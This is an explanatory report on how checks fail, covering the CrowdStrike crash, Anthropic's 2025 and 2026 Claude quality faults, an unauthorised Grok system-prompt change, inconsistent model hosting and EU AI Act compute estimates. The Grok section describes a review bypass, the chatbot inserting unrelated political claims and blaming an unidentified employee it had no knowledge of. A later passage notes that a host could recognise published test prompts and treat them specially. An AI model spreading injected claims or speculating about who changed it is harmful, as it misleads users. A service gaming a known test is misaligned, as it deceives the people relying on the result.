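### Validation against a schema

A schema formally describes what a file may contain, such as the fields it must have and the type and range of each value. A validator is a program that checks a file against the schema and rejects it if it does not fit. CrowdStrike's validator checked the new patterns against the definitions file, which allowed 21 fields, and passed them. But the program supplied a different number of fields, so a file could fit the schema and still crash the sensor. CrowdStrike has since added a build step that compares the number of fields in the definitions with the number the program supplies.

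A schema that agrees with the program can still let through a wrong value in the right form. This invented schema is for a service that runs an AI model:

```
temperature:       number from 0 to 2
reasoning effort:  low, medium or high
maximum length:    whole number from 1 to 100,000
```

This kind of validation would reject a temperature of 10, an effort of "hihg" or a file with no maximum length. But if an engineer enters a temperature of 0.1 instead of 1.0, or "medium" instead of "high", the file passes. The validation suits mistakes of form but, like any reasonableness check, can miss wrong values that are plausible.

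### Tests that never reached the field

CrowdStrike had also tested the new type of pattern in operation. Its automated tests used 12 cases, all with a wildcard in the 21st field. A stress test on 5 March used a pattern designed to match any possible value. The company then released four patterns in March and April, and these worked because they also had wildcards in the 21st field.

According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released the July patterns on the basis of the March test, trust in the validator and the earlier successful releases. None of these was evidence about the 21st field. The Centaur's engineers had likewise tested their software with different constants from the ones used in flight. Loading the July file on one ordinary Windows computer would very probably have exposed the fault, since a routine event was enough to trigger the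 crash. CrowdStrike now tests every new pattern before release, and its tests of each pattern type put a specific value in every field.

### Release in stages

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27. In those 78 minutes, it could reach any computer that was online and running version 7.11 or later. Withdrawing it did not repair the machines that had already crashed, many of which kept restarting and crashing again. About 99 per cent of sensors were back online ten days later.

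In a staged release, a company sends a change to a small "canary" group first, watches for trouble, and sends it to progressively larger groups if nothing goes wrong. CrowdStrike already released new versions of its program this way, starting with its own staff and then early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. CrowdStrike did not release pattern files in stages.

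If the first group had contained 1 per cent of the machines that crashed, the fault would have reached about 85,000 computers instead of 8.5 million. That assumes CrowdStrike would have waited for reports before continuing, and noticed that the machines had stopped sending any. Starting with the company's own computers could have spared customers altogether. CrowdStrike has since begun releasing pattern files in stages, with a wait between them, and lets customers choose when and where to install the files. The wait delays protection against new attacks, which the patterns are meant to detect quickly.

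Staging works only if the fault appears in an early group. A fault that crashes every machine appears at once. A fault that affects one computer in 1,000 has about a 63 per cent chance of appearing in a group of 1,000. One that depends on the date or on heavy traffic may not appear until much later. A fault that makes a product slightly worse may appear in the first group without anyone recognising it.

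### Three faults in Claude

Anthropic also tests changes on canary groups, but in August and September 2025 three faults made some of Claude's answers worse for weeks. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes two of the faults to how the company had set up its servers and the third to a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a chip.

| Fault | Began | Models affected | Share of requests | Repaired |
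|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong type of server | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour | From 4 September |
| Wrong configuration on some servers | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Not published | 2 September |
| Compiler fault | 25–26 August | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Not published | 4 and 12 September |

The routing fault sent some ordinary requests to servers Anthropic had configured for a forthcoming version of Sonnet 4 that could take in up to a million tokens (words or parts of words) at a time. Anthropic repaired it by changing the routing logic, so the fault was partly in the program and partly in a setting. It affected few requests until 29 August, when a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic between servers misdirected many more. A staged release of the original change could not have revealed this increase,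 because the traffic change came 24 days later.

About 30 per cent of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. This is much higher than the share of requests affected because each person sends many. Even at a rate of 0.8 per cent, someone who sent 45 requests would have had about a 30 per cent chance of at least one being misrouted, if each had been routed separately. In practice, a conversation that reached a wrong server tended to stay there, so some users had far worse service than others. Misrouting was rarer for customers who reached Claude through other companies, peaking at 0.18 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and less than 0.0004 per cent on Google's.

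The second fault was a configuration error on servers that used TPUs, Google's AI chips. The error sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. A user who asked a question in English might see a Thai word in the middle of the answer, and generated code might contain an obvious syntax error.

The compiler fault was harder to find. Claude chooses each token by calculating a probability for every candidate and picking at random from the likely ones. Anthropic used a fast approximate method to find the most probable candidates, and the compiler fault made this method return completely wrong results for certain models and batch sizes. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the fault until August, when Anthropic's engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the problem it was for. In that older problem, steps running at different levels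 of numerical precision produced conflicting results. A default compiler setting had caused it, but comparing settings with their intended values would not have revealed the compiler fault.

### Why Anthropic's evaluations missed them

Users began to complain in early August, and Anthropic opened an investigation in late August, about three weeks after the routing fault began. On 12 September, Anthropic announced in its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had identified the causes.

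An obvious failure gets a much faster response. Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2025) describes a wrong network setting that stopped requests to several Claude models from completing on 14 December 2025. The company restored service in 78 minutes. Poor answers are harder to recognise as a fault than requests that never complete, because a working model sometimes gives similar poor answers.

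Anthropic says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. A hypothetical test shows how noise could have hidden the routing fault in its early weeks.

```
Questions in the test:                  1,000
Usual score:                            80%
Standard error:  √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000) = 1.3 percentage points
Fall in score if 0.8% of answers fail:  0.8% × 80% = 0.64 percentage points
```

Even if every misrouted request produced a wrong answer, the score would fall by only half its standard error, the typical size of a chance variation. The test would need about 15,600 questions for the fall to reach two standard errors. The real effect was probably smaller, because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. In the worst hour, the score would fall by nearly 13 points on the same assumption. That would be hard to miss, but only if the test questions were routed the same way as users' requests.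 Anthropic now plans to run evaluations continuously on the systems that serve the public.

The company's privacy rules were another obstacle because they limited engineers' access to the conversations in which users had seen problems. The three faults also overlapped and produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints did not point to a single cause.

Anthropic could avoid the noise with a more direct check, which would count the ordinary requests that reach servers meant for very long ones. The count should be close to zero. Someone has to think of the particular mistake before writing such a check, whereas an evaluation can in principle detect a fault that nobody foresaw. For the second fault, Anthropic added a test for unexpected characters to its release process, which would catch another stray Thai word but not a fluent answer that is wrong.

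### The change to Grok's instructions

A system prompt is a set of written instructions an AI model receives before each conversation. It is configuration data written as ordinary text, so checking it against a schema reveals little about whether it is right. On 14 May 2025, at about 3:15 am Pacific time, someone changed the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. Grok then began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on unrelated subjects.

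In a statement that VentureBeat reproduced, xAI said the change was unauthorised and had bypassed its review process for prompt changes. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reported that xAI had reversed the change. The company promised further measures to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. It also began publishing the prompts.

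The statement did not name anyone or explain how the change got past the review. Grok's reply to a user attributed the change to a "rogue employee", but a chatbot has no special information about who edited its instructions. The Decoder (2025) pointed out that xAI had given the same explanation for an incident in February. If both explanations are true, xAI's response in February left a way around the review.

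A required second approval prevents a change from taking effect until another authorised person accepts it. The release system itself has to refuse unapproved changes, because anyone with access to the live prompt can ignore a requirement that exists only as a policy. A program can also compare the live prompt with the approved copy every few minutes, which would catch a change made by another route. Publishing the prompt lets outsiders look for mistakes, as long as the published version is the one in use.

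Reviewers usually see the proposed setting before they judge it, which can bias their approval. A reviewer would probably still have stopped the instruction to Grok because it was obviously strange, but a change that seems sensible to both its author and the reviewer will pass.

### Changes that seemed sensible in 2026

Two such changes reached users of Claude Code in the spring of 2026. Anthropic traced a month of complaints to three causes in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. One was the default "reasoning effort", a deployment setting that controls how much the model thinks before it answers. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default from high to medium because long delays were making the program appear frozen. In its tests, medium effort had given slightly worse results with much shorter waits. Users said they would rather have better answers, and most stayed on the default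 even after Anthropic made the setting more visible. The company reversed the change on 7 April and now calls the lower default the wrong trade-off.

This value was a deliberate choice, so comparing the live setting with the approved one would have shown a match. Reviewers could have questioned the choice only with better evidence about what users wanted.

The second change, on 16 April, added a line to the system prompt that limited Claude's final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more, and its text between tool uses to 25 words. Anthropic had seen no decline in several weeks of internal testing. It then ran a broader set of evaluations while removing lines of the prompt one at a time, and one evaluation showed a 3 per cent drop for two models. The company removed the line on 20 April.

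The remaining cause was a programming error. Anthropic meant to clear old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for over an hour, but the program cleared it again on every later turn, which made Claude forgetful. The error passed several human and automated code reviews and the automated tests. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and an unrelated change hid it in most of the sessions that staff tried. When Anthropic later had Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6 review the faulty code, Opus 4.7 found the error but Opus 4.6 did not.

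InfoQ (2026) reported that internal staff had been using different builds of the program from those the public used. It also described an audit by a user, Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 session files and found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first towards editing straight away. Anthropic's account does not confirm all her findings, but she did not need to know the company's settings because she compared what the software did at different times.

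### The same model at different hosts

Customers can compare companies in a similar way. An open-weight model's parameters are public, so any company can run the model and sell access to it. Each company chooses its own software and settings, and a customer who asks for the model by name may not know which ones it uses.

*Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) reports a test of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. The company ran the 2025 problems from an American mathematics competition 32 times at each host, always requesting high reasoning effort. Several hosts then made repairs, and Artificial Analysis updated the scores.

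| Host | First score | Score on 20 August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebras, Fireworks and four others | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Parasail | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Groq | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| Amazon | 83.3% | 80.0% |
| Microsoft Azure | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| CompactifAI | 36.7% | Not shown |

A Microsoft engineer explained that Azure scored low because the company was running an old version of vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. That version ignored the requested effort level and used medium for every request. The error gave no warning, but a comparison with other hosts exposed it.

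A low score does not always mean a mistake. CompactifAI sells compressed models that are cheaper to run, and Willison thought this helped explain its low score. Its customers had presumably chosen a cheaper product, though they may not have expected the score to drop so much.

### Comparing a host with the developer's own service

The developer of an open-weight model can provide a reference for everyone else. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, also sells access to them through its own service. In Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025), the company said that its K2 model performed inconsistently at different hosts and that customers had no easy way to check. Its verifier concentrates on tool calls, the structured messages with which a model asks other software to run a search or carry out some other action. Going by the description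 in EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, a guide to one version of the test, and by vLLM's published results, it works roughly as follows:

1. A program sends the host a fixed set of conversations, each with a list of tools that the model may use.
2. It records whether the model ended each reply with a tool call or with ordinary text.
3. It compares that decision with the one Moonshot's own service made in the same conversation.
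4. It checks each tool call against the tool's schema.

The verifier sums up the third step in an F1 score. Precision is the share of the host's tool calls that came where the reference also made one, and recall is the share of the reference's calls that the host also made. F1 combines them:

```
F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
```

vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* shows how much such a test can reveal. An engineer ran K2 on vLLM and put it through the verifier's 4,000 requests. Moonshot's service had made 1,286 valid tool calls. The engineer's copy made 218.

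The main cause was a missing setting, "add_generation_prompt", which marks where the user's message ends and the model's reply should begin. For security reasons, vLLM passed on only the options that a model's files explicitly declared, and Kimi's files accepted this one without declaring it. So vLLM dropped the option without warning, and the model tended to continue the conversation as plain text. As with CrowdStrike's 21st field, the fault was a mismatch between parts that each followed their own rules.

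After Moonshot declared the option and corrected a second formatting problem, the number of valid calls rose to about 1,000. Precision was 81.96 per cent and recall 85.24 per cent, for an F1 score of 83.57 per cent. More than 300 calls still failed the schema check. The engineer found that the model sometimes called tools that were not on the list. Moonshot's service uses an extra program to prevent this. The reference was therefore the model plus Moonshot's own safeguards, so a host could fall short of it even with every setting correct.

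### Host testing in 2026

Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* announced a broader verifier in 2026, alongside the Kimi K2.6 model. Users had reported odd benchmark scores, and Moonshot traced a significant portion of them to wrong decoding settings, which control how a model picks each token. Temperature sets how random the choice is, and "top-p" limits it to the most probable tokens that together reach a given probability. Moonshot's own service now enforces a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 when the model reasons before answering.

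The new verifier first tests whether a host enforces the permitted settings. Only hosts that pass go on to the five benchmarks, which cover images, long mathematical answers, tool calls and programming. The long answers can expose memory faults and effects of compression that do not show up in short answers. The full set took about 15 hours on two servers with eight chips each.

Moonshot calls the differences between its service and other hosts "widespread", but the announcement gives scores only for its own service. The company also competes with the hosts it tests. It has published most of the verifier, so hosts and customers can repeat those tests, and it plans to publish a table of results.

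In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) studied requests from the last three months of 2025 in a market with 29 hosts. Prices for the same model were often close, but speed, the length of text a host accepted and error handling varied more. They did not test whether the answers were equally good. They work for a company that directs customers' requests to different hosts.

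*KBF* (2026) flagged 12 of 42 model services on 11 reseller platforms as inconsistent with the advertised model. Ten of the 12 were advertised as one of the two most expensive Claude models, which fits deliberate substitution better than accidental wrong settings. However, most of the services were measured in only one round.

Comparing single answers is unreliable because a model can give different answers to the same question. Suppose a correctly configured service answers "yes" to a borderline question 90 times in 100, and a badly configured one does so 70 times. One answer from each will match 66 per cent of the time. *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) therefore sends each request many times and compares how often each answer appears. It corrects for the differences that chance would produce between two samples from the same model. Its measure agreed closely with one based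 on the model's internal probabilities, but the paper could make that comparison for only three services.

All these tests depend on the prompts the testers choose, so a setting that affects only very long conversations could go unnoticed. A host could also recognise a published set of prompts and handle them with special care. A match with the developer's service does not rule out a shared error, such as a mistake in a template that every host has copied.

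## Training compute reported under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act classifies models partly by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train them, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Each company estimates the figure for its own models. Unlike a wrong setting in a running model, which can show up in the model's answers, a wrong compute figure does not affect how the model behaves, but it can change the company's legal duties.

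### What the threshold decides

The Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks. The provider must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use a lower threshold, 10²³ FLOP, to help decide whether a model counts as general-purpose.

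Companies can estimate compute before training starts, when there is no model to test. The Commission accepts that compute is an imperfect guide to what a model can do, and it can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) recommended raising the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP because they thought the current one would capture too many models, including older ones that probably posed no systemic risk.

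### Two ways to estimate the number

The Commission's guidelines describe two methods. The first starts from the hardware:

```
C = N × L × H × U
```

Here *C* is the training compute, *N* the number of chips, *L* the training time in seconds, *H* the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and *U* the average share of that speed the chips achieved. In one of the Commission's examples, a company trained a model for 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100 chips, which have a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second. At 50 per cent utilisation, that comes to about 6.6 × 10²³ FLOP.

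The second method starts from the model:

```
C ≈ 6 × P × D
```

*P* is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and *D* is the number of tokens in training. The factor of 6 is the number of operations the computer performs per parameter for each token. The forward pass, which produces the model's prediction, takes two operations, multiplying the parameter by an input and adding the result to a running total. The backward pass, which works out how to improve the prediction, takes four, two to carry the error back to the previous layer and two to find how the parameter should change.

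```
Forward pass:                          2 operations per parameter
Backward pass, error carried back:     2
Backward pass, change to parameter:    2
Total for each token:                  6
```

The formula leaves out some of the computation in attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the others. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues got 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP with the formula and 4.06 × 10²⁵ with a detailed calculation, a difference of about 6 per cent.

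*D* counts every token each time the model trains on it. One of the Commission's example models has 2.6 billion parameters and trained on the same 61 billion tokens 164 times, so its *D* is about 10 trillion. Entering 61 billion instead would make the compute estimate 164 times too small.

A provider can use either method, or any other, as long as it believes the result is accurate to within 30 per cent of the reported figure. The provider must document its assumptions, but the guidelines do not require a second estimate.

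### Entering all of DeepSeek-V3's parameters

DeepSeek-V3 is a language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. It is a "mixture of experts", meaning it sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens.

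```
Active parameters:   6 × (37 × 10⁹)  × (14.8 × 10¹²) = 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP
All parameters:      6 × (671 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) = 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP
```

The first result is a third of the threshold and the second is six times it. Erben and colleagues recommend counting only the parameters active for a given token, because the model doesn't use the others to process it.

The mistake is easy to make because the Commission's guidelines define *P* as "the total number of model parameters". They offer the formula only for some "dense" models, in which every parameter is used for every token, but a reader could miss that restriction. A colleague who repeated the calculation from the same guidelines and technical report could easily enter 671 billion too. A reasonableness check would probably not catch the error, since 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP is an ordinary figure for a large model and not far above Llama's.

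DeepSeek's chip-hours show the error. The company reports that pre-training, the stage that used the 14.8 trillion tokens, took 2.664 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s. The H800 is a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, with slower connections between chips but the same peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second for 16-bit numbers.

```
2,664,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × (989 × 10¹²) = 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP
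```

This is the most the chips could have done at full speed without a pause. DeepSeek did some of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which the chips process twice as fast, but even if it had used them throughout, the limit would be 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the chips could not have performed 6.0 × 10²⁵ operations in the time. The correct figure requires the chips to have averaged 35 per cent of their 16-bit peak, which is within the range of 20 to 60 per cent that Erben and colleagues give as typical.

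This comparison works without knowing the chips' actual utilisation, because utilisation cannot exceed 100 per cent. However, both calculations must cover the same work. DeepSeek's total of 2.788 million GPU hours includes 119,000 for teaching the model to handle longer texts and 5,000 for later training. Comparing that total with the 14.8 trillion pre-training tokens would add a discrepancy of nearly 5 per cent even if all the figures were correct.

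Other calculations support the lower figure. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) puts the model's training at about 250 billion operations per token, or 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total. This is 13 per cent more than the short formula gives, perhaps because the paper's figure includes attention. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimates 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and about 2.5 million chip-hours, using its own cost model and a rule of thumb for the number of tokens.

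Reported chip-hours can also contain errors. DeepSeek's report gives the same total as "2788K" in a table and "2.788M" in the text. *DeepResearchEval* (2026), which tests AI-written research reports, includes a statement that DeepSeek-V3 took "2,788M" hours, a thousand times too many. Training would have lasted about 155 years at that figure on the 2,048 chips DeepSeek used. An automated fact-checker rejected the statement, but a human annotator seems to have accepted it.

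### A peak speed that is twice too high

The peak speed in the hardware formula is also easy to get wrong. Nvidia's datasheet for the H100 gives a 16-bit speed of 1,979 trillion FLOP per second "with sparsity". This feature doubles the speed by skipping half of the parameters, which must be set to zero in a regular pattern. A company that trains its model without sparsity should use half the printed figure.

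The table shows the effect on DeepSeek-V3's pre-training at two assumed levels of utilisation.

| Peak speed entered (trillion FLOP per second) | At 50% utilisation | At 60% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| 989 (correct) | 4.7 × 10²⁴ | 5.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 1,979 (with sparsity) | 9.5 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |

At 60 per cent, using the wrong line of the datasheet would take the model across the threshold. The Commission uses speeds without sparsity in its worked examples, but does not mention the difference in its definition of *H*, "peak theoretical performance".

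There is no error if the company also measured utilisation against the higher speed. Chips running at 495 trillion FLOP per second achieve 50 per cent of 989 trillion or 25 per cent of 1,979 trillion, and both give the same total. The total doubles only when someone multiplies the higher speed by a utilisation measured against the lower one, for instance by taking 50 per cent from an engineer's log and 1,979 trillion from the datasheet.

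### Two formulas that can share an error

The two methods look independent because one uses chips and time and the other uses parameters and tokens. But engineers often calculate utilisation from the speed at which the model gets through its training data. They multiply the tokens processed by the operations each token needs, then divide by what the chips could have done at full speed. If a company puts that utilisation into the hardware formula, the hardware cancels out:

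```
U = (6 × P × D) / (N × L × H)

C = N × L × H × U = 6 × P × D
```

The two estimates will then agree exactly, however wrong *P* is. Entering 671 billion parameters for DeepSeek-V3 would give a utilisation of 628 per cent, an error somebody should notice. But entering 74 billion, double the active parameters, would give 69 per cent, which is high but possible, and the company would report two matching figures that are both twice the correct value.

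To keep the estimates separate, the company has to get the utilisation from another source, such as counters on the chips that record the operations performed. To save memory, a training program may discard the results of the forward pass and calculate them again later. The counters include this repeated work, although the Commission does not require companies to count it. If the program repeats the entire forward pass, the chips do 8 operations per parameter instead of 6, and the hardware estimate is a third higher even if nobody has made an error.

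### The Joint Research Centre's comparison

Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 pairs of estimates from a database kept by the research organisation Epoch AI. The estimates in each pair differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a spread of ±0.68. Erben and colleagues also cite earlier work in which the methods differed by a factor of 2 at most, even when the researchers had to guess some of the inputs.

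The study recommends that regulators require estimates from both the hardware formula and the parameter formula. The hardware formula covers any kind of training and reveals less about a model's design, but it cannot separate two jobs that share a chip. The parameter formula can assign operations to each stage of training, but it needs details that companies may want to keep secret. Reporting both makes under-reporting harder because the two figures have to be consistent.

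However, an annex to the study suggests combining the two into a single final figure, their harmonic mean. For estimates *a* and *b*, this is 2*ab*/(*a* + *b*). Applied to DeepSeek-V3 with the wrong number of parameters, it gives a believable result:

```
Parameter estimate (671 billion):       6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP
Hardware estimate (50% utilisation):    4.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP
Harmonic mean:                          8.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP
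Larger estimate ÷ smaller:              12.6
```

The mean happens to fall on the correct side of the threshold, but it is 2.7 times the figure for active parameters. The ratio of 12.6 suggests a mistake, but nothing about the mean does.

The harmonic mean is more dangerous when one estimate is too low, because it can never be more than twice the smaller value. Suppose training a model took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The hardware estimate is right, but a misplaced decimal point makes the parameter estimate 2 × 10²⁴. The mean is then 3.6 × 10²⁴, so the extra duties are not applied even though the model is at twice the threshold.

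Erben and colleagues also propose that the regulator compare the estimates, but suggest treating a gap as implausible only when it is more than tenfold. The misplaced decimal point produces a gap of exactly tenfold, so it would pass this check. Averaging can reduce small random errors once two estimates agree. If they disagree, a company should find out why before combining them.

### A tolerance that fits the 30 per cent margin

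The Commission's 30 per cent margin implies a much tighter limit than tenfold. If a company reports *R* and is within the margin, the true value lies between 0.7*R* and 1.3*R*. Two estimates that both meet the margin differ most when the true value is 1.3 times the smaller and 0.7 times the larger, which makes the larger 1.3 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.86, times the smaller. If the ratio is higher, at least one estimate is outside the margin.

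A limit of about 1.9 would therefore be reasonable, although it is far looser than the few per cent that radiotherapy departments allow between two dose calculations. It would easily catch the wrong parameter count and the misplaced decimal point, but it could miss a doubled chip speed, depending on the original gap between the two estimates. If they had matched, doubling one would give a ratio of 2, which exceeds the limit. If the hardware estimate had been lower than the other by a factor of 1.4, doubling it would make it higher by about the same factor, and the comparison would pass.

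There would also be false alarms. If the ±0.68 in the Joint Research Centre's comparison is a standard deviation, a fair number of its 23 pairs probably differed by more than 1.9. But a company has its own records of chips and tokens, so it should do better than an outsider working from published details. If a comparison failed, the company would only have to explain the gap, perhaps by pointing to repeated forward passes.

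The margin leaves some cases undecided even when the estimates agree. A company that reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP could have used 1.04 × 10²⁵, and one that reports 1.4 × 10²⁵ could have used 9.8 × 10²⁴. For reported figures between about 7.7 × 10²⁴ and 1.43 × 10²⁵, the regulator would need a more detailed calculation to know whether a model is above the threshold.

### Work that both estimates leave out

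Companies increasingly train models on synthetic data, which is text written by another model. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company has to count the computing used to generate this data unless the data are publicly accessible. This includes discarded samples, so a company that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 has to count the computing used to generate all 100.

This can outweigh the training itself. Generating a token takes only a forward pass, at 2 operations per parameter. If the generating model is the same size as the model in training and the samples are equally long, the relative costs are:

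```
Generating 100 samples:   100 × 2 = 200
Training on 10 of them:    10 × 6 =  60
```

If an engineer counts only the chips in the training run and the tokens the model trained on, both formulas will leave out the 200. The two results may then agree exactly while covering less than a quarter of the work, and comparing them more closely will not reveal the error because both contain it.

One remedy is to start with all the hours the company's chips ran during the project and assign each block of hours to a purpose. Someone then has to justify every exclusion against the guidelines, which exclude from the count model evaluations, failed experiments and the training of a larger "parent" model whose abilities the company transfers to a smaller one. The total would still omit computing done on other companies' chips. For example, a developer that buys text generated by a rival's model cannot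 see how much computing went into it.

The Commission's rule is disputed. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry submission in the German parliament's lobby register, argues that companies cannot isolate the computing behind the part of a synthetic dataset they end up using. The rule partly avoids this difficulty by counting discarded samples too, but a company still has to know which datasets went into which model. Erben and colleagues would also leave out synthetic data that could be used to train other models, because it resembles text written by people. Two estimates made in good faith could therefore differ by far more than 30 per cent if one used Erben and colleagues' definition and the other used the Commission's.

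### Confidentiality and outside estimates

According to the industry submission, a model's training compute "could be highly sensitive information", a point raised about businesses that modify someone else's model and may not know how much compute the original took. This is a good reason not to publish every input, but the inputs could still be checked confidentially. The guidelines include a commitment to protect trade secrets, and the Commission can demand the documents behind an estimate. A company could give its chip-hours to one reviewer and its parameter count to another, and let them compare only the totals.

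Outsiders already estimate compute from public information. When the Commission published its guidelines in July 2025, the technology news site The Stack reported that Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10²³ FLOP and another 126 that might be. The available evidence was therefore inconclusive for more than a third of the 327 models. An outside estimate can reveal a mistake in a company's arithmetic, but if it relies on the company's own parameter count, it will repeat any mistake in that count.

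Erben and colleagues suggest several sources of evidence that do not depend on the developer. Cloud companies know which chips a customer rented and for how long, although about three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe, where the Commission may be unable to demand records. Electricity use gives a rough estimate of chip-hours. Regulators could also investigate models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. This last check might have flagged DeepSeek-V3, since DeepSeek claimed that it was comparable to leading closed models. The chip-hours suggest that the flag would have been mistaken, but those figures also come from DeepSeek. A company that wanted to deceive the regulator could invent consistent figures for chips, hours, parameters and tokens.

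### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission could not enforce these rules until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine companies up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit that evaluates models has 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Erben and colleagues' forecasts of how many models would pass 10²⁵ FLOP by dates up to August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007. At the upper end, 36 people could not examine every estimate in detail, but a program could compare two figures for each model and flag the models whose figures disagree.

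The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests, one on safety, security and monitoring and the other on copyright and training data. The second set went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Companies can be fined for incorrect or misleading answers, so even an unintentional input error could lead to a fine.

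Compute estimates were not among the main subjects of the AI Office's first requests, but Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office expects companies to have already checked whether their models meet the criteria for systemic risk. A company that entered the wrong number of parameters could have made that check in good faith and reached the wrong answer.

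In October, Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported that the Commission was reviewing the replies, and noted that a request does not in itself establish a violation. Companies have until 2 August 2027 to make models they released in the EU before August 2025 comply, so the Commission may have to wait for the figures for some of these models.

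## What made the checks independent

Most of the errors described so far passed at least one check. The table lists what each check shared with the work it tested and how each error was found. The last row is the worked example on training compute, not an actual mistake.

| Case | Wrong input | Size of the error | Check in place | What the check shared with the first work | What revealed the error |
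|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emirates flight 407 | Weight of 262.9 tonnes instead of 362.9 | 28% too low | Comparisons with the flight computer | Very little, but the crew skipped or misread them | The tail strike and overrun |
| Milstar launch | Filter constant of -0.1992476 instead of -1.992476 | Ten times too small | Sign-off by eye, comparison with reference tables | The tables contained the same wrong constant | Loss of control in flight |
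| Edmonton pump | 28.8 mL per hour instead of 1.2 | 24 times too high | A second nurse | The pump setting and a label showing 28.8 | The infusion ended in about four hours |
| Glasgow radiotherapy | Dose scaling applied twice | 67% too high | A senior planner's review | Possibly the figures on the form | The same mistake in another patient's plan |
| Edinburgh radiotherapy | Dose not divided between two beams | Twice too high | A second manual calculation, then a separate program | The same method, then a dose altered to match | Staff completing the records |
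| AI hacking tests | Internet connection left open | On instead of off | Each company's review of its own part | A belief that the machines were isolated | A search of old test records |
| METR's time horizons | Penalty on steep curves | Up to 20% for recent models | Reruns on a second harness | The same fitting program | Not published |
| CrowdStrike | Pattern that used a 21st field | One field too many | A validator and earlier tests | A definitions file that allowed 21 fields | Crashes around the world |
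| Azure's copy of gpt-oss-120b | Medium reasoning effort instead of high | Score of 80% instead of 93.3% | An outside benchmark of several hosts | Only the model and the questions | Better scores at other hosts |
| DeepSeek-V3 (example) | 671 billion parameters instead of 37 billion | 18 times too high | A colleague's repeat calculation | The same guidelines and technical report | The reported chip-hours |

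In the flight, launch, pump and radiotherapy cases, the correct figure or the means to work it out was available before the damage was done. In three of them, someone noticed a discrepancy but treated the independent evidence as the mistake. The first officer at Melbourne thought he had miscopied the weight, managers in Denver attributed the low roll readings to new constants, and the Edinburgh staff blamed the second program.

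The cases differ in how much a second person could have helped. The wrong weight and the wrong filter constant were slips, which a colleague starting from the source would probably not have repeated. Catching the misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular required a check that covered both companies' work at once, such as a test of the finished machine. METR's penalty was a modelling mistake, so a colleague who reran the program would have got the same answer.

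### How dependence weakens a check

These cases are mostly known failures, so they cannot show how much protection a more independent check would give. Swain and Guttmann's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (1980) offers a way to estimate it. The handbook was written for analysts who calculate the risk of accidents at nuclear plants, and it defines five levels of dependence between one person's error and the next.

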